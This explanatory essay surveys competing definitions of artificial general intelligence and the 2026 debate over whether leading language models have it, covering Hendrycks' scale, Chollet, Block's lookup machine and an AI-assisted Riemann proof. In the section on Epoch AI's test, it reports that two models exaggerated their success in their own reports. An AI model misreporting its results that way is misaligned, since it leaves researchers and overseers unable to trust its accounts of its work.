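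An ordinary adult would not score 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that the full score represents someone highly proficient in all ten areas, and that a college degree is not enough. Their sample questions include one on the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, one on the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and one that involves calculus. Their table of results has no human scores, so it doesn't show how far below 100% a typical graduate would score.

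In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so no newer model had an official score. Other people can score newer models themselves, because the test is a list of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, but two graders might reach different totals.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the uneven profile in the table "jagged". They argue that developers hide a model's weaknesses by using its strengths to compensate for them. For example, a developer may put a whole project's files in the prompt because the model cannot store what it learned yesterday, or connect the model to a search engine because it recalls facts unreliably. In their view, these workarounds create an illusion of general ability and will fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

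Hendrycks and colleagues also compare the mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts, but their total adds the ten area scores together, so a strength can make up for a weakness. Multiplying the scores instead would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero. The researchers accept that the total can mislead and recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that no single number can represent general intelligence without arbitrary choices. On that view, a capable system may fail at tasks that look easy to people, and such a failure alone does not show that it lacks general intelligence. An excellent IQ score also does not show that a system's abilities are broad.

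### The definitions side by side

| Definition | Test it implies | Ordinary adult | Leading model in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfredson's statement | IQ tests, or a checklist of abilities | About average, by design | Has most of the abilities; lasting learning is doubtful |
| Legg and Hutter | Expected reward in all computable environments | No exact score possible | No exact score possible |
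| Chollet | Speed of learning new skills, given priors and practice | High | High within a new game; low if training text counts as practice |
| OpenAI | Comparison with people across most paid work | Fails | Not shown to pass |
| Morris and colleagues | Percentile among skilled adults on most non-physical tasks | Probably emerging | At least emerging; higher levels depend on the tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Tasks in ten areas | Below 100% | No official score; GPT-5 had 57% |

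### Unequal treatment of people and machines

If no single person does most economically valuable work, a machine could fail OpenAI's test and still have the general intelligence that people have. The test may still be the right one for forecasting unemployment. Hendrycks and colleagues separate these questions by comparing an AI with an individual and reserving the term "Replacement AI" for a system that makes human labour obsolete. They also reject profit as a measure. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can earn $100 billion, but a product can earn billions without being intelligent, as the iPhone has.

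People can make a similar mistake about machines by crediting one model with the achievements of several. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 came from an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society notes that Astra formalised and verified the proof, so the discovery is evidence about OpenAI's systems as a group and not about Astra alone.

If a brain injury left a lawyer unable to form lasting memories but still able to reason, talk and recall the law, she would lose at most ten points on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. Few people would say that she was no longer intelligent. GPT-5 lost the same ten points for a deficit that Hendrycks and colleagues call "amnesia". A definition of general intelligence that requires lasting memory would exclude the lawyer, but without that requirement, a model cannot be disqualified just because it lacks lasting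 memory, however much that limits its usefulness.

One possible reply is that people normally form lasting memories, so the lawyer has lost an ability typical of her kind. But this judges an individual by what is normal for its kind instead of by what it can do, and it is unclear what kind a language model belongs to. The same difficulty comes up with the senses. A deaf person would lose most of the ten points for auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence, so it seems unfair to draw that conclusion from GPT-4's zero for hearing.

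The unequal treatment can also favour machines. A law student passes the bar exam by applying a small part of what lawyers have written to new cases. A model has been trained on far more of that writing, and can sometimes pass by recognising a familiar problem. *Defining AI Agents* explains that Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it, so they would give the student and the model equal credit. Chollet would give the student more, for learning efficiently. Broad knowledge and efficient learning can produce identical answers on familiar tasks, so telling them apart requires problems that neither the student nor the model could have studied.

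### Whether human intelligence is general

Several of these definitions assume that human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, rejected this assumption on a podcast in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports him saying that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to people. One of his examples was chess, which he said people play badly compared with computers because they cannot hold enough possible moves in memory. He had objected to the term "general intelligence" before, and Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk in Paris in which he explained that Meta preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence".

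Hassabis replied on the social network X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, which Legg and Hutter's formula measures, means doing well in all computable environments. By general intelligence, Hassabis meant the capacity to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He compared the brain to a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent. He also found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

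LeCun answered at greater length in a February 2026 paper with Goldfeder and colleagues. They doubt that the brain is close to a Turing machine, but argue that it would make little difference if it were, because limited time, memory and attention let people handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. In their view, people feel general because they cannot perceive the rest.

A yes-or-no rule that depends on 30 binary inputs is a table with about a billion entries. Nearly all such tables have no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to memorise it, which no person could do. Any finite machine would also run out of memory on a somewhat larger table. If general intelligence required the ability to learn any such rule, no person or machine would have it, and the term could not distinguish a person from a chess program.

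Hassabis's criterion, by contrast, is too easy to meet. A laptop also approximates a Turing machine, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. Hassabis applied the description to AI models as well as brains, yet a month later he said at Davos that such systems were nowhere near human-level AGI, so he must have had a further requirement in mind. Goldfeder and colleagues quote him elsewhere as saying that an AGI should do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do".

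Both sides accept that people can learn a wide but limited range of tasks, so much of their dispute is about whether to call that range general. The rest is about what engineers should build. Goldfeder and colleagues want engineers to give up AGI as a goal and aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to exceed people at any human task and to do useful tasks that people cannot. They would measure it by how fast it learns.

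Their case for specialisation rests partly on AlphaFold, a system built to predict protein structures, which far outperformed earlier methods. They add that training one network for several tasks can make it worse at some of them. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that all learning methods do equally well on average over every possible problem. The theorem is weaker support than it seems, because it gives every problem equal weight, while the problems people care about share a lot of structure. The general factor in models' test scores also suggests that broad improvement is possible.

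Goldfeder and colleagues' goal, a system that could learn any human task, would require more range than Hendrycks and colleagues do, since the tasks would include physical ones. That breadth is hard to reconcile with the paper's advice that the AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry. Goldfeder and colleagues also don't specify which tasks count as useful, so a test of their system would need a list of tasks, as Chollet's does.

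### Thresholds and degrees

OpenAI's definition has a sharp threshold in principle, because a system either outperforms people at most valuable work or does not. In practice, whether a system meets it could depend on how that work is counted.

Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold for AGI at 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the models they tested fail because the standard requires parity across the whole profile. Judging music is worth 1%, so a model that could do everything else would score 99% and not count as AGI. A tone-deaf professor could fall short in the same way. With this rule, as with exact match, a very small improvement can change the verdict.

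Morris and colleagues' scheme has a series of thresholds, each of which is exact once someone has chosen the tasks. But the 50th percentile is not a natural boundary, and the 45th would have worked as well. Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that even the human level "is an arbitrary point".

The other three definitions treat general intelligence only as a matter of degree. IQ places people on a continuous scale. Legg and Hutter's sum and Chollet's efficiency can take any value over a range, and neither definition sets a point where general intelligence begins. One could set that point at the median adult's score, but that choice would be based on people and would not follow from the definition.

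A threshold in a definition is not evidence of a phase change. If each month's model scored one point higher than the last on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, one of them would be the first to count as AGI, even though progress had been steady.

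## The argument over whether current AI has general intelligence

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026), argues that AI already has general intelligence. The researchers set no threshold for it and accept that any exact cut-off would be arbitrary. They think we can recognise clear cases without one, since people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not. The article drew letters to the journal and many replies elsewhere, some from critics who thought it weakened the meaning of AGI enough for machines to qualify.

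### Five premises

The argument rests on five claims:

1. People have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues assume this and set aside the view that nobody does.
2. General intelligence means enough breadth (ability in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and enough depth (strong performance in those areas). It does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a mind that works like a human one, or superhuman ability.
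3. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
4. We should judge machines in the same way.
5. Leading language models provide at least as much evidence of general intelligence as we ask of individual people.

Johnson explains in an article for the University of California that the evidence for the last claim falls into three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation. The middle tier includes gold medals in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative work. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which few people achieve. Chen and colleagues argued in February 2026 that models had reached the middle tier, which is more than we expect of most people.

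If all five claims are true, current models have general intelligence, so a critic has to reject at least one. Yann LeCun would reject the claim about people, since he denies that human intelligence is general. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) attacks Chen and colleagues' definition, which starts from the idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. Feser writes that this is circular if "cognitive" means "requiring intelligence". He also finds it too loose to distinguish intelligence from imitation, just as "yellow metal" does not distinguish gold from pyrite.

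This criticism of the definition is fair, but people could tell gold from pyrite long before they knew about atoms, by weighing and hammering the metal as well as looking at it. A wide range of unfamiliar tasks could similarly test for intelligence. Feser would disagree. He believes that computers can only mimic thought, because they respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning, and he compares them to stage magicians, whose methods could never produce real magic. Everyone agrees that sleight of hand is not magic, but Feser's comparison only works if processing symbols cannot amount to reasoning, which is what he needs to prove.

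The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) makes the milder objection that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so current AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another. This objection is harder to answer because the models' abilities are so uneven, but it counts more against the article's headline than against the claim that models have some kind of general intelligence.

### Ned Block's machine

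In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass any conversation test without being intelligent. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour, and keep those in which one side's replies make sense. They might keep the replies consistent by basing them all on one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds the stored conversations that match everything typed so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. In Block's view the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply in advance.

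Block accepted that minds quite different from ours could be intelligent. He imagined Martians with such minds and thought it chauvinist to call them unintelligent. But he argued that at least one way of producing sensible replies involves no intelligence, so behaviour alone cannot prove that a system has it. The philosopher Tim Maudlin used that example against Chen and colleagues in the discussion at Daily Nous. He added that knowing an answer came from an unaided person is relevant evidence, because we credit others with intelligence when we think they are doing something similar to what we do.

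The machine would be far too big to build. Block estimated that an hour's test would take about 100 sentences, with perhaps 10^15 meaningful options for each, which makes 10^1500 conversations. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) gets 10^400 for conversations of only 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. It also proposes a measure that would expose such a machine. For a table with m entries of b bits each, the "intelligence density" is

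log₂ m / (m·b)

With one-bit entries, this is 0.5 for a table of 4 entries and about 0.01 for a table of 1,024. For 10^400 entries, it is practically zero, no matter how good the conversation is.

Block answered that his machine only has to be logically possible. That is enough to refute a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies, but it is a much weaker objection to an inference from behaviour, which needs only to identify the most likely explanation. A language model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so it can store replies for only a vanishingly small fraction of those conversations and must produce most of its replies in some other way. *Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates the difference with a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so has no answer for 13 × 12. The small networks that learned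 clock arithmetic could answer sums outside their training data because they had found a method.

Maudlin considers the size of the machine irrelevant. He thinks language models show that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the visible universe. But this argument assumes that language models are unintelligent.

Block's paper also gives a more practical warning, using the example of a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones's games are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of his intelligence because the grandmasters came up with the moves. Similarly, a solution that a model reproduces from its training text isn't evidence of the model's intelligence.

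### A mechanism that we know

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects to judging people and models by the same standard. He argues that we know language models work by predicting tokens through statistical optimisation, and that this is enough to explain their behaviour without appealing to intelligence. He says we have no such alternative explanation for people.

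The objection fails, I think most readers would agree on reflection, for two reasons.

We can know that a network learned to predict tokens without knowing what it computes when it makes a prediction. Researchers had to examine the internal workings of networks to discover induction heads, for example. Even a complete account of the mechanism would not rule out intelligence, since people would be no less intelligent if neuroscientists explained all human behavior by the activity of neurons.

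In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of another reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In 1964 psychologists reported that pigeons could learn to pick out photographs with people in them, even photographs they had never seen, but this does not show that pigeons reason flexibly. In a more recent study, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable, but the models stayed confident when evidence was thin or conflicting, while people became more cautious.

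These are good reasons not to trust a single test. However, the models' misplaced confidence is also behaviour, and researchers found it by testing more than the final verdict. The example supports wider testing and does not show that behaviour is uninformative.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, which they find hard to reconcile with general intelligence. The estimate is weaker evidence, because economic effects also depend on costs and on how quickly companies change the way they work.

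### Pattern-matching and new problems

According to a common objection, language models only recombine patterns from their training text, so they must fail on problems that are really new. Several contributors to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on a philosophy blog, made this objection by saying that models can interpolate, filling the gaps between examples, but cannot extrapolate beyond them.

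Another contributor replied that this distinction is hard to apply to text. Suppose that 100 independent features describe a text, and that a new text has a 90% chance of falling within the range of the training data on each one. The chance that it falls within the range on all 100 is only about 3 in 100,000, so with this many features, nearly every new text counts as extrapolation.

A more useful question is whether models have solved problems that nobody had solved before. In early 2026 the evidence that they had was modest. Models had answered some of the questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but researchers who worked on the problems warned that several of the solutions were already in the literature and that the right expert could easily have found the others. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cited Terence Tao's view that the models had mainly searched and recombined existing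 techniques. One contributor to the Leiter discussion saw no reason to expect original proofs from models.

Nine months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. A formula estimates how many prime numbers lie below a given number, and the hypothesis, proposed in 1859, puts a tight limit on how far the true count can differ from that estimate. Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The proof is 17 million lines long. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs.

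Claude could not have copied this proof from its training text, because nobody had written one, so the result refutes the claim that language models must fail on new problems. Claude may have mainly combined known techniques in a new way, but human mathematicians do that too, so this would not set models apart from people. Mathematicians cannot easily judge whether it did, because there is no readable version of the proof. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce one, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

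MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one in which two ideas might work together, and that he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore evidence of what a mathematician and a model can do together, but it does not show that Claude would have found the same route alone.

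A test by Epoch AI, published in October 2026, had a very different result. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 2%. Both models also exaggerated their success in their reports.

The contrast may arise because a proof checker gives a definite verdict on every step, while a training experiment is slow and its results are noisy. But the two cases also differ in the models, the resources and the amount of human guidance, so it is unclear which of these differences mattered. Epoch's result is good evidence that these models were poor at one kind of invention. Most people could not have invented the method either, so the result is only weak evidence that the models lacked general intelligence.

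### A model of the world

Critics also say that language models have no model of the world they write about. Chen and colleagues answer that a system has such a model if it can predict what would happen if circumstances were different. This standard is too low, because Block's machine could answer any such question from its list, and nobody would say that it had a model of the world. A better reply would cite evidence about what happens inside a network, or about how it copes with an unfamiliar environment.

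Some of that evidence has since appeared. While playing the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra recorded the state of each level in compact notes and worked out what each control did. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this "extraordinarily" vindicating, because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit models of the world. He added that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is, which he considers the key question. The objection no longer holds for every model and task, though Chen and colleagues' own reply to it fails.

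Text can also leave out things that people know. Brian Leiter, who runs the blog and teaches law, notes that models tend to decide cases more like law students than like judges. He attributes this to their training on written judgments, which omit many of the considerations that sway a court. This is a gap in knowledge, but law students have general intelligence, so the gap cannot show that models lack it.

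### A body and goals

Chen and colleagues deny that intelligence requires a body. They argue that we would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent. Will Conner objected at Daily Nous that Hawking was still an embodied person who acted on his own initiative. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* adds that children begin to learn through touch, movement and imitation, and that abstract reasoning builds on this experience.

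Hawking's case shows that a person can keep their intelligence after losing most movement, but not that anyone could develop it without a body. Whether that is possible is an empirical question, and a model that reasons well across many subjects would show that it is, even if children need a body. Tan and Jaiswal, in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, argue that a body is also the key to demonstrating AGI convincingly, because no objective test is widely accepted. But a system could have an ability before anyone was convinced that it did.

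Daniel Story pointed out at Daily Nous that the reply conflicts with Chen and colleagues' own definition of general intelligence. They define it by the cognitive tasks that people can do, and some of those tasks involve controlling a body, yet they call it biased to require such tasks. They could resolve the conflict by limiting the definition to tasks that need no body, as Morris and colleagues did in their levels of AGI.

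Chen and colleagues concede that the models of early 2026 did not form independent goals or act without a prompt. They compare the models to an imagined Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately but only when asked. Conner replied that general intelligence might well include forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them flexibly, and that the comparison does not rule this out.

He is right that the Oracle settles little, because it is unclear whether a perfect answering service would have general intelligence or only a great deal of knowledge. A better reply is that an employee who works only on assigned tasks can still be intelligent, provided they can work out what each task requires. ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to this, since nobody tells the player the aim of the game, and leading models now do well on it. Choosing which problems are worth solving is a further ability, and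 Alpöge made that choice in the case of the Riemann hypothesis.

### The amount of training data

Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the words a language model needs. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain standard plays as well as one who took a single year. Elisa Freschi, another contributor at Daily Nous, found this inadequate. She thinks the difference is so large that it suggests a different process, with children recognising patterns while models depend on sheer quantity.

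The chess example works only if intelligence means what a system can do now. By Chollet's definition, the faster learner is more intelligent. Chen and colleagues can defend their conclusion under their own definition, but they have not shown that Chollet's is wrong. Freschi's inference is also uncertain, because a slow learner may still end up with a general method, as the networks that learned clock arithmetic did.

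A contributor to the Leiter discussion suggested comparing models with people given the same energy and space. Doing otherwise, he wrote, is like firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing that we have achieved flight. Equal resources would be fair for comparing efficiency. But a projectile cannot steer, whereas a model that needs more energy than a person may still solve the same range of problems.

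### "AGI has arrived"

Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, both said in September 2026 that AGI was here. Huang said "AGI has arrived" after the release of GPT-6 Astra. Both men had a commercial interest in the claim, since OpenAI sells access to Astra and Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use. AGI Society noted that Huang, like Brockman, had not named a test.

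AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed, and found that no test was generally accepted. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. There was no direct evidence for other proposals. AGI Society could point only to earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which asks whether a system can create something that its designers cannot explain.

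Marcus replied to Brockman on the day of the release. He called Astra impressive but, like ARC Prize, did not take its success on the games as proof of AGI. He expected it to have many problems with open-ended, real-world tasks. He also proposed trying Astra on ten tasks from a bet he had made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. As far as Marcus knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them. The two had agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of general ability.

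The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning the basics of an unfamiliar video game, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Others require producing Pulitzer-quality books and Nobel-quality discoveries with little or no human help. An ordinary adult could perhaps manage four: the film, a similar task about a novel, the video game and a short biography. Passing eight would therefore be impressive evidence of generality, but a system that failed could still have the general intelligence people have.

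The tasks are specific, unlike Brockman's and Huang's statements, but whether AI has completed some of them is still a matter of judgement. For example, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis might count as a discovery of the required quality, but Alpöge's guidance was probably more than "little or no" human help.

### What researchers believe

The best-known survey on the subject appeared in a March 2025 report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, about 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI.

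This figure comes from a question about whether a particular method would work, but people often cite it as if it showed that most experts deny that AI has general intelligence. Someone could consistently doubt that scaling alone would produce AGI and also think that models reached it after developers added other kinds of training. The survey also predates GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra and the proofs of 2026. Respondents who disagree about what AGI means may have given the same answer for different reasons.

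The discussion at Leiter Reports is more recent, from February 2026, but its contributors chose to take part, so it is not a survey. Their answers ranged from "No, of course not" to the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini's opinion that AI had reached human-level intelligence more than two years earlier.

Experts disagree about what it means to ask whether current models have general intelligence, so a majority opinion could not settle the question. Their opinions can still show which arguments specialists find persuasive and how well their expectations have held up. One contributor who works on computer vision thought that language models were probably near their limits, but he did not trust his own forecast because the models had already done things that he would have assumed required human intelligence when he entered the field.
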